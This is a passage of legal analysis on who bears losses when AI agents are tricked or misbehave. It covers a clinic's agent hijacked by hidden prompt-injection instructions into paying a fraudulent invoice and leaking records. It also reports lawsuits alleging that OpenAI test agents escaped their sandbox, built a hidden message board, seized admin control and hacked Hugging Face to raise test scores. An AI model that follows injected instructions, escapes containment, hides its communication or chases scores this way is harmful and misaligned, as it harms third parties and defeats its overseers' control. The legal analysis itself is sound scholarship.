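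Another dealer avoided a loss with a simple check. It had agreed to buy six Explorers for about $220,000 and also received false wiring instructions, but its staff became suspicious and contacted the seller, who said the instructions were not genuine.

According to McDonald Hopkins' *Businesses beware*, most courts now use some version of this approach, which lawyers call the imposter rule. The party that fails to check suspicious details usually bears the loss.

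| Case | Amount | Who bore the loss | What counted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arrow Truck v. Top Quality* (2015) | $570,000 | Payer | It received conflicting account details and did not check them |
| *Bile v. RREMC* (2016) | $63,000 | Person owed the money | His lawyer knew of an earlier attempt and warned nobody |
| *Thomas v. Corbyn* (2025) | $475,000 | Payer | The payee's name and method of payment had changed |
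| *TransAmerican v. SMUD* (2025) | $248,885 | Payer | Its staff were suspicious but did not confirm the details |
| *Yangtze v. Ohio Valley Trackwork* (2026) | about $45,000 | Payer | The account belonged to an unknown person in another state |

Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (2025) describes *Thomas* as the first California appeal on the point. In that case, the telephone number in the false email did not work either. Horvitz & Levy add that the person who was owed the money received no fake emails until after the transfer, so he had no chance to spot the fraud.

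In the second California case, described in CalTax's *Municipal Utility That Got Scammed Can’t Stiff Legitimate Contractor* (2025), one utility employee called the request "sketchy" and another called it "shady". According to Spidell's *The phishing pole*, staff phoned the Texas supplier at 6:54 and 6:55 p.m., after its office had closed, left no message, and sent the money.

In *Yangtze Railroad Fasteners International USA Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork Inc* (2026), the Ohio Court of Appeals considered a fraudulent email sent from a supplier's genuine address. The supplier was in Maryland, but the payment account was at a bank in New Mexico and belonged to "Lucille A. Tierney DBA Yangtze Railroad Materials". Nobody at the customer had heard of Tierney in nearly two decades of business with the supplier. The court accepted that the customer might reasonably have missed some oddities in the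 emails, but held that it should at least have telephoned. Abshier thinks the decision signals that Ohio may adopt the rule used elsewhere. The judges left that question open because the supplier had not challenged the rule.

A payer who checks the payment details can win a dispute over the loss. Rycroft (2026) describes a buyer who asked the seller's manager whether a British bank was correct but didn't ask about the account number. The trial court found the seller more responsible for the loss, and the appeals court agreed.

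If the clinic's agent pays a changed account without any check, the clinic will probably have to pay its supplier again. The clinic could argue that no employee saw the new account name, but the supplier would answer that the clinic chose to let software pay bills without human review. The agent also had access to the new name and could easily have compared it with the one on file, so a court might be less forgiving of the missed discrepancy than if a tired bookkeeper had overlooked it. The agent's vendor is usually not part of these disputes. Even if its product caused the mistake, the clinic may have to pay the supplier first and then bring a separate claim against the vendor.

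The result could differ if the supplier's agent was deceived instead, for example if hidden instructions made it send the clinic false bank details from the supplier's real address. In *Beau Townsend*, the appeals court discussed a 1945 Ohio case in which a boy posed as the attendant of a car park that had closed for the day, took a customer's car and crashed it. The 1945 court held that the company, which had failed to keep the boy out, could be liable if the customer had reasonably trusted him. A supplier that carelessly lets a stranger control its agent is in a similar position, although Ohio courts have not applied the 1945 case consistently. The clinic would also need to have taken reasonable care.

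### Crime insurance

Businesses often buy crime insurance that covers losses caused directly by computer fraud. Insurers have argued that if an employee sends the money, the employee's decision comes between the fraud and the loss, so the loss is not direct.

The manufacturer American Tooling lost about $834,000 after receiving new bank details in emails that seemed to come from a Chinese supplier. Its insurer, Travelers, pointed out that employees had taken several steps before sending the money, including checking that the work was finished. The appeals court held in July 2018 that the policy covered the loss, as *Sixth Circuit Finds Insurer Obligated to Cover Loss from Fraudulent Email Scheme* reports.

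Other courts have sided with insurers. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a criminal telephoned an oil company to change a supplier's bank details, then sent a supporting email. An employee called the number on the attached letter to confirm the change. The Fifth Circuit regarded the email as incidental to payments the company had authorised. In *Mississippi Silicon v. AXIS* (2021), the same court denied cover under a computer-fraud clause that applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent. Employees had known about and approved the transfers, totalling just over $1 million. The company could collect only $100,000, the limit of its separate cover for "social engineering" (fraud that works by deceiving people).

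Using an agent to pay bills affects both kinds of cover. When no employee acts between the email and the payment, the insurer loses its best argument that the loss was indirect. It is harder to predict how a clause requiring that the payment was made without the clinic's knowledge or consent would apply, because the clinic did not know about this payment but had consented to letting the agent pay bills. Social engineering cover often requires that the criminal deceived an employee, and an agent is not an employee. A clinic with only that cover could be insured if its bookkeeper paid the false invoice but not if its agent did.

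### Gross negligence in the European Union

Under the EU's existing payment law, the payer's provider generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent, as Zammit and Savona explain. Gross negligence means falling far below the ordinary standard of care. The directive's example is keeping a security code beside the card, where a thief could easily find both. Regulation E requires American banks to disregard a similar mistake. The provider has to prove gross negligence, and a record that the right credentials were used is not necessarily enough. Banks and business customers can agree to different terms, so the clinic might have less protection than a consumer.

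EU law also keeps a decision point in many online payments. The payer normally has to authenticate each payment with a code or device tied to the exact amount and recipient. An agent paying a new supplier's invoice may therefore have to wait for a person to confirm the payment. The law makes exceptions for payees the customer has marked as trusted and for secure payment systems used only by companies, and a clinic that wants to automate its bill payments would probably try to use one of these exceptions.

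A user who never saw a message cannot have been grossly negligent in reading it, so a bank would have to point to something the user did earlier. It would be hard to fault a manager who connected an agent through the bank's own service with a low spending limit, but much easier to fault one who pasted the clinic's banking password into an agent's settings and ignored a warning about hidden instructions. Payers must take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and they can lose their protection if they deliberately breach this duty, even without gross negligence.

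If the agent had asked for approval and an employee had clicked "yes", the bank could examine whether that click was grossly negligent. The bank would struggle to call it that, because most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. It might have a stronger case if the screen had plainly stated that the account number was new.

The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. It keeps the refund for unauthorised payments, but according to Freshfields, a provider with good reason to suspect the payer of fraud may delay the refund for up to 15 business days. A consumer who approves a payment to a criminal impersonating their own payment provider also gets a full refund if they promptly tell the provider and the police. The provider can refuse only if it proves fraud or gross negligence. This refund would not cover a payment to a criminal impersonating a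 supplier.

The deal's rule on unauthorised transactions could matter more for agents. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a transaction that a fraudster "initiates or changes" will count as unauthorised, and the provider will be liable for the full amount. A criminal who uses hidden instructions to make an agent pay has arguably initiated the payment, and one who swaps the account number on a real invoice has arguably changed it. But this wording comes from a press summary, and a court would have to apply the regulation's own text.

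Providers must also check that the payee's name matches the account. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) reports that providers that don't offer this check will be liable for misdirected payments. If an agent receives a mismatch warning and pays anyway, the bank may say that the customer ignored the warning, even though no person at the clinic read it.

None of these changes will help victims soon. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, and national representatives considered the text on 22 April 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026). A European Parliament committee voted on it on 5 May. In June, Ecovis expected the rules to apply about 21 months after publication in the EU's Official Journal, which means 2028 at the earliest.

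### Reimbursement in the United Kingdom

Britain has gone furthest in protecting victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone is deceived into authorising a payment. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims for domestic transfers. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 from a claim and do not have to pay more than £85,000. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 but reduced it after parts of the banking industry objected.

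The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would not cover a clinic with 60 staff. It excludes card payments, international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Customers must consider relevant warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer the firm's questions and agree to a police report. A firm can reject a claim for lack of caution only if the customer was grossly negligent, and it cannot use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability made the fraud harder to resist.

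A consumer whose agent is hijacked might not be protected by either of two sets of rules. In an APP scam, the consumer is deceived into authorising the payment, but here the criminal deceived only the agent. Under a separate UK rule, unauthorised payments are refunded unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. But a bank could argue that the consumer authorised the payment by giving the agent access, and that nobody deceived the consumer. If the bank won on both points, the consumer would have less protection than someone who had personally fallen for the same invoice.

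For ordinary scams, firms had reimbursed £316 million under the scheme by the end of March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, counts all recorded APP losses, including many outside the scheme. By that measure, the share that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. It still ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they recorded cases differently.

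Frontier Economics estimates that monthly fraud losses were also about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and other changes may explain part of the fall. But the differences between firms are encouraging. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by no more than 23%. Firms with bad figures one year often improve the next anyway, but the worst had been receiving at least 25 times as much fraud per pound as the best, a gap probably too large to be bad luck. Receiving firms also had a new reason to act, since they now paid half of each refund.

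Some criminals seem to have moved to payments outside the scheme. Losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though the second increase began before the scheme. This shift affects whether the policy was worth its cost. Frontier Economics put firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, below the £73 million fall in fraud. If the entire £39 million rise in international scams came from criminals avoiding the scheme, the net fall would be only £34 million, less than those costs. However, Frontier Economics thinks the fall could be £91 million once late reports arrive, and that fraud would probably have grown without the policy.

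There is little sign so far that people are less careful when they expect a refund, which is the usual objection to reimbursement. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution over the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. They rejected 0.2% as false claims, where the customer had not been a victim.

These figures would not reveal every kind of carelessness. Firms told Frontier Economics that the caution rule was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, so a low rejection rate partly reflects a high legal standard. A survey in January 2025 found that only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, so most could not have become less careful because of it. The data make it unlikely that reimbursement has caused a large rise in carelessness so far, but people could behave differently once they know about it.

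With agents, the risk of carelessness shifts to when users choose their settings. Someone who knows the bank will refund a bad payment might give an agent a higher spending limit or let it pay new suppliers without asking. The promise of a refund could plausibly affect this decision more than it affects whether someone falls for a convincing phone call, because the user decides calmly and the benefit is obvious. The £100 deduction would be a weak deterrent if the agent saved its user several hours of work a month. A bank can see an unfamiliar account receiving money from many customers' agents on the same morning, and if it had to refund those customers, it would have a strong reason to stop the payments.

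## Whose act it is when an agent acts

A bank that refuses to refund the clinic's $90,000 may argue that the clinic authorised the payment by letting its agent pay bills. That is a claim about attribution, the legal step of deciding whose act it is when a machine acts. Attribution is separate from fault. An order placed by software can bind a clinic even if the clinic took every precaution, and a careless vendor can owe compensation for a leak even if the leak does not count as the vendor's act.

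Attribution matters most when a law depends on who did a particular thing. Anti-hacking laws punish whoever enters a computer without permission, contracts bind whoever agreed to them, and discrimination laws apply to whoever turned an applicant down. It matters less in negligence cases, because a claimant can usually point to something a company did before the harm, such as connecting an agent to patient records.

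In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent's authorised acts bind the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. A court deciding who acted has to pick a person or a company, and courts have picked differently depending on the law they were applying.

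### The user acts: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop on websites for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and chose not to have the Assistant send a label identifying it as an AI agent, which would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA allows a claim against someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss.

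In March 2026 a trial judge found that Amazon would probably win and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. The users had given permission, but Amazon had not. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the order. Judge Milan Smith's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), holds that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers.

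The result depended on how the product sends its messages. Comet runs on the user's computer. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The browser on the user's computer then contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's directly.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that Safari does not choose which sites to visit, whereas the Assistant acts by itself on directions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon argued that the Assistant's acts should therefore count as Perplexity's.

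Earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, but the judges only assumed that the company "accessed" Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer, but the Assistant does more than passively collect such data.

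Smith began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," he wrote, so the Assistant could not have accessed anything in the legal sense. The court then considered whether Perplexity had used this tool to enter Amazon's computers. It held that Perplexity had not entered them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, and that the user had entered them with the Assistant's help.

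The second step is harder to justify than the first. If the Assistant is a tool, it can't be the actor, but that leaves two candidates: the user, who chose the goal, and Perplexity, whose servers determined the steps. The distinction between them rested on which computer contacted Amazon. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the blog's host, Eric Goldman, compares the case to one about a remote video recorder, in which a court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Nobody presses a button for each of the Assistant's steps, and the route of the messages seems to have served as the test instead. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what vendors do to help their users, and to treat a vendor as the actor once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

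The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and its words have the same meaning in a civil case. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress meant to make such customers criminals. This reason is much weaker when someone sues for compensation, because the ruling would not put anyone at risk of prison.

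Smith wrote that the court's opinion does not create a legal regime for AI agents or address whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims", which include negligence and product liability. He also left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant enough to enter Amazon's servers itself. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the court, at this early stage, judged only whether Amazon was likely to succeed and did not give final judgment. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns developers not to treat the ruling as a safe harbour, a rule that protects parties who follow stated practices.

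The August ruling sent the case back to the trial court. Amazon tried again to block Perplexity and lost in the appeals court on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Perplexity's success could end up costing its users money. In a footnote, the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which are a contract with the customer. Goldman asks where this leaves people who use the Assistant against Amazon's wishes. If they are the ones accessing Amazon's site, they may also be the ones breaking the contract.

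### When the agent obeys a stranger

In the Amazon case, the Assistant was shopping at its user's request and had not been hijacked, so Perplexity could argue that any intent behind its acts was the user's. Suppose instead that a user asks only for running shoes, but hidden text on a web page makes the Assistant enter an account at another company and copy what it finds.

If the Assistant is a tool, the natural answer is that the stranger used it, just as someone who takes over a neighbour's drone is the one flying it. But the court also considered which computer made contact, and here that is still the user's. In the Amazon case, the person giving directions also owned the computer, so the judges didn't have to decide whether giving directions or owning the computer mattered more.

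Whose act it was may not matter much under the CFAA, because the Act requires intentional access and the shopper did not intend to enter anyone's account. The shopper has less protection against a contract claim, since breaking a contract usually requires no intent. A website whose terms make customers responsible for everything done through their accounts could try to enforce those terms against someone whose agent was hijacked.

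Blaming the stranger also does little to help the company that lost its data, because it may never find out who the stranger was. It would turn next to the vendor, with the kind of tort claim that the Ninth Circuit left open. Amazon raised the danger of cyberattacks through the Assistant, but its evidence was thin. According to Smith, only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's. Perplexity said that it had dealt with the problems and that the expert could not fully reproduce them. A company that had lost data would have much better evidence.

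Many office agents also do not act through the user's computer, the feature that protected Perplexity. In the ShadowLeak attack, the request that sent out the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers. Cooley advises that agents that do not go through the user's computer carry a greater risk for their developers. A vendor could still argue that the customer directs what happens on the vendor's servers, but this argument is weaker when the agent is directed by an attacker whom neither of them authorized.

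### The business acts: statements and contracts

Courts have readily treated an AI system's words as the business's own when the system speaks to the public for that business. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule, that he could not, and the airline refused to pay.

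British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal said Air Canada's position amounted to claiming that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Schneier presents this as the airline's own argument. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another.

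In *Moffatt*, the tribunal attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada, but that alone did not make the airline liable. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that somebody reasonably relied on. The tribunal separately found that Air Canada had not taken enough care to make the chatbot's words accurate. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, so *Moffatt* matters mainly because its reasoning is so simple.

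The German ruling of June 2026 on Google's AI search summaries is closer to the clinic's problem, because the raw material came from outsiders. Schneier explains the ruling through an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company carries whatever its customers say and is not liable for it, while a newspaper is liable because it chooses what to print. Ordinary search results link to other people's pages, but an AI summary rewrites them, and the court regarded the summary as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

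On this reasoning, a company cannot disown its system's output just because somebody else wrote the input. But Google was answering for its own system's mistakes, which nobody had planted instructions to produce. If a stranger used hidden text to make the summary falsely accuse someone of a crime, Google could at least say that it had been attacked. The accusation would still appear in Google's words at the top of Google's page, so the attack seems a better argument that Google was not at fault than that the statement was not Google's.

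Schneier would extend the principle to everything an agent does. He argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the people or organisations that deploy them, just as it holds a company responsible for what its human writers produce and binds it to contracts its human representatives sign. Otherwise, a business could escape responsibility for a job by giving it to software, and would have a strong reason to replace careful people with careless machines. This is a good argument against letting deployers off entirely, but a weaker one for making them pay when the vendor could have prevented the harm more easily.

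US contract law already answers part of the question. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each one. Such a program can form a contract with a person, or with another program even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. The drafters' notes compare these programs to tools, whose users are responsible for the results, but add that courts might have to reconsider if programs became able to act autonomously.

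Under these rules, the man whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship for Davos could not have avoided the agreement merely by showing that he was asleep, but he could still have argued that it was not his. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The state laws similarly bind a person to an electronic message if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any way, including by showing that a security check worked. Neither rule specifies whose act it is when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

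The 1999 Act has a rule for mistakes that relies on a decision point. Someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 boxes instead of 10, can cancel the transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return what arrived and not have benefited from it. The drafters hoped this would encourage sellers to add confirmation screens. But the rule protects only an individual who made the error. If the clinic's own assistant orders 100 boxes from a supplier's software, no individual has made an error, and the clinic must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually less generous.

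Hidden instructions make the question harder still. Suppose a stranger who earns commission on referrals to an honest wholesaler hides instructions in an email, and they cause the clinic's assistant to order $5,000 worth of gloves. The wholesaler receives the order from the clinic's usual system and ships the gloves. The clinic would say that the stranger placed the order, as if a burglar had used the reception computer. The wholesaler would answer that the clinic chose to let this software place orders, and that nothing about this one looked wrong. If the clinic had bought supplies this way before, the wholesaler probably has the better case, since it relied on an arrangement the clinic had set up. The clinic could more easily disown an order ten times the usual size going to a new address.

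### The vendor acts for the deployer: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every application failed. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

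Federal discrimination laws mainly apply to employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. However, the laws also cover an employer's agents, in the legal sense of the word. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday was such an agent. She rejected his other theory, that it was an employment agency. On the facts he alleged, employers had given Workday the job of deciding whom to reject, which their own staff traditionally did. Lin distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates by its own criteria. She did not think it mattered that software made the choice instead of a person at Workday.

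In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on a preliminary basis as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 or over join. Workday denies discriminating, and Lin did not find in either order that it had. She assumed in the first that Mobley's allegations were true, and considered in the second whether the applicants' claims were similar enough to handle together.

Workday's position differs from Perplexity's mostly because the statutes differ, even though both vendors supplied the judgment behind each step. The Ninth Circuit had to decide who entered a computer, under a law it was reluctant to expand because people can go to prison for breaking it. Lin had to decide whether a company performed part of an employer's job, under laws that explicitly mention agents. Mobley's theory also allows the same rejection to count against both vendor and deployer, because an employer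 that rejects people through Workday's software is still rejecting them.

Mobley's theory could matter for agents that take over a whole task. An assistant that decides which invoices to pay is doing a bookkeeper's work, which is closer to the screening Workday's software allegedly did than to what a spreadsheet does. But the theory depends on the wording of employment laws, and it would not make a vendor liable for a data leak unless the law on data leaks also covered those who act for a clinic. Workday would also be liable for choices its own product made, whereas an agent that follows hidden instructions is carrying out a stranger's choices.

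### Nobody can blame the machine: California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, which is reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. In the clinic's case, the rule covers the vendor that built the assistant, any consultant who adapted it, and the clinic itself.

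The section does not create a new kind of claim or specify whose act the AI's act was. A claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can show that another "person or entity" was at fault. An AI system is presumably neither, so a jury could not assign it 30% of the blame and reduce the victim's compensation by that amount.

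AB 316 would have barred the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. It is much less useful against the clinic's vendor, which would argue that the assistant followed a criminal's orders, not that it acted on its own. That is an argument about causation and another person's fault, and AB 316 allows both. Its success depends largely on whether the vendor could have foreseen the attack, and vendors that publish success rates for prompt injection plainly did foresee such attacks.

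Even if the attack was foreseeable, the vendor may save money by blaming the criminal. Since 1986, each defendant in a California injury case has paid only its own percentage of non-economic damages, such as compensation for distress. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man sued a bar after an attack in its car park. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker and 20% on the bar, and an appeals court let the bar pay only its share of the non-economic damages. If the clinic's patients sued over their distress at the theft of their records, the vendor and the clinic would both want the jury to put as much fault as possible on the criminal. However, a claimant can usually collect all economic losses from any liable defendant.

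### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in autumn 2026 may show how much AB 316 changes. Both concern an attack in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first suit on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes LASST's allegations in detail. Many of them come from OpenAI's own technical report and one by the research nonprofit METR.

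According to LASST, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety classifiers switched off. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and could reach only an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory, which they turned into a hidden message board. By 26 May they had used a flaw in the tool to get onto the internet, and on 26 June they took administrator control of it. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents looking for data that would improve their test scores used leaked passwords and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the message board took part.

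LASST claims that OpenAI broke the same California anti-hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and does not ask for damages. An OpenAI spokesperson called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue, because Hugging Face has not joined the case. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack when they should have been doing other work. The argument is serious, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a 2023 case brought by the state's medical association. OpenAI could still reply that explaining AI incidents is part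 of such a group's normal work.

If the case gets past that point, LASST must still prove knowledge, which could be difficult. The anti-hacking law covers a person who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's access. AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but OpenAI could still say that none of its employees knew the agents were entering Hugging Face. A court would have to decide whether this is a legitimate denial or the forbidden defence in different words.

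LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The timing supports this allegation, since OpenAI restarted the tests after taking the compromised tool offline, but the support is weaker if OpenAI had reasonable grounds to think it had closed the gap. A company can also know that agents have escaped before without knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers.

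California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second lawsuit on 16 November, and it depends less on who did the hacking. He claims that OpenAI misled people about its testing and created a public nuisance (roughly, a condition that threatens the public's safety or rights) by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court order, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation, as Stanciuc reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). These claims concern what OpenAI's people did and said, so the state can win without proving that anyone at the company knowingly entered Hugging Face.

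Bonta also argues that the attack was foreseeable. By his account, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In Farrell's *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (2026), Bonta predicts larger and more frequent attacks without outside pressure on the company. Both lawsuits are new, and a decision on whether OpenAI broke the law is probably a long way off.

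In these cases, OpenAI built the agents, chose their task and ran them itself, so it cannot attribute the hacking to a customer, as Perplexity did with the shopping. Nor did an outsider inject instructions to attack Hugging Face. The lawsuits could establish how far a company is responsible for break-ins by its own agents, but they will not settle how a vendor and a clinic should divide a loss after a criminal has tricked the agent.

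### Whose act the clinic's leak was

The stranger is the easiest person to hold responsible for the theft of the patient records. The assistant had permission to open them and the stranger did not, so if the assistant is treated as a tool, the stranger used the clinic's software to break in. A prosecutor could make that case if the police ever found the stranger. The patients and the clinic would still have to argue over who bears the $400,000 loss.

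A patient would say that the clinic disclosed the records, because the clinic's assistant sent them from the clinic's account. *Moffatt* and the German ruling support this up to a point, because the clinic, like Air Canada and Google, chose the software and used it in its own business. But Moffatt relied on something the airline's chatbot told him, while the patients relied on the clinic to keep their records private. Even if the email counts as the clinic's act, a patient suing in negligence would still have to prove carelessness.

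The Amazon ruling gives the vendor only weak support for arguing that its customer acted and it just supplied a tool, even apart from the court's refusal to decide tort claims. A Comet user tells the Assistant what to look for, whereas the clinic's assistant had only a standing instruction to summarise the mail, which somebody may have given months before. If the assistant also runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor cannot make the technical argument that helped Perplexity most.

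None of this makes the leak the vendor's act, because the vendor did not choose the recipient or want the records to leave. It may be more accurate to say that the email was the stranger's act alone, and that the clinic and the vendor should answer only for what each did beforehand. AB 316 fits that approach, because it stops defendants from using the machine as an excuse and leaves the jury to compare what the people and companies did.

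The $90,000 payment is harder to deal with this way. Banks and suppliers need to know whether a payment or an order counts as the clinic's, and they often have no reason to ask how carefully the clinic set up its software. A wholesaler that receives an ordinary-looking order for gloves cannot wait for a jury to compare everyone's precautions before shipping them. Contract law will therefore often treat the assistant's act as the clinic's, even when a court deciding negligence would put most of the blame on the vendor.

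## What vendors owe

Even if the theft of the records was the stranger's act, the clinic and its patients can sue the assistant's vendor on the grounds that it built the assistant carelessly or that the assistant was defective. Software companies rarely lose such cases. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) concludes that developers in the United States face "essentially no liability" in tort for purely economic harm, such as the cost of a data breach.

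### Why software makers have rarely paid

Much of the vendor's protection comes from the licence, the contract a customer accepts before using the software. Vendors use it to disclaim implied promises about quality, exclude claims for carelessness and cap any remaining liability. Suppose the clinic pays $12,000 a year for its assistant and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The clinic would bear at least $388,000 of its $400,000 loss. Musser reports that US courts routinely enforce such terms, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate. A vendor that expressly promised security would be bound by that promise, but very few vendors make one. Musser cites a 2008 survey that found no reported decision clearly holding that a software vendor had broken an express warranty.

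The economic loss rule can protect a vendor even where no contract does. It generally bars negligence claims for financial losses that did not come with injury or property damage. Judges justify the rule between strangers by the danger of unlimited liability, since one mistake in widely used software can cost thousands of businesses money. They justify it between a vendor and its customer on the ground that the two could have agreed in advance who would bear the loss. The clinic's $90,000 payment is a purely financial loss, and so is most of what it would spend on investigating the leak and notifying patients.

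Claimants do better when software injures someone. Musser cites US cases that went ahead after a faulty heart monitor burned a patient's heart and after a computer chip made a truck stall in an intersection. States also apply the economic loss rule differently. Florida confines it to product liability cases. In a lawsuit over a data breach at Target, a federal judge reviewed the rule in 11 states and found that in six of them it did not bar the claims on its face.

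Under product liability law, the clinic might not have to prove carelessness, but software may not count as a product. Courts have disagreed, mostly allowing claims where the code was part of a physical object such as the truck. An essay on Lawfare, a website about law and security, argues that the traditional tests of whether a thing is tangible and whether it is a product or a service work badly for AI. The vendor of an assistant that runs on remote servers would say that it provides a service.

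*Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things* also lists the criminal's intervening act among the reasons commentators have doubted that claims over insecure software could succeed. Musser adds that tort law disfavors duties to stop other people from causing harm, especially when the defendant would not be liable for carelessly causing the same harm itself.

### What changes when nobody clicks

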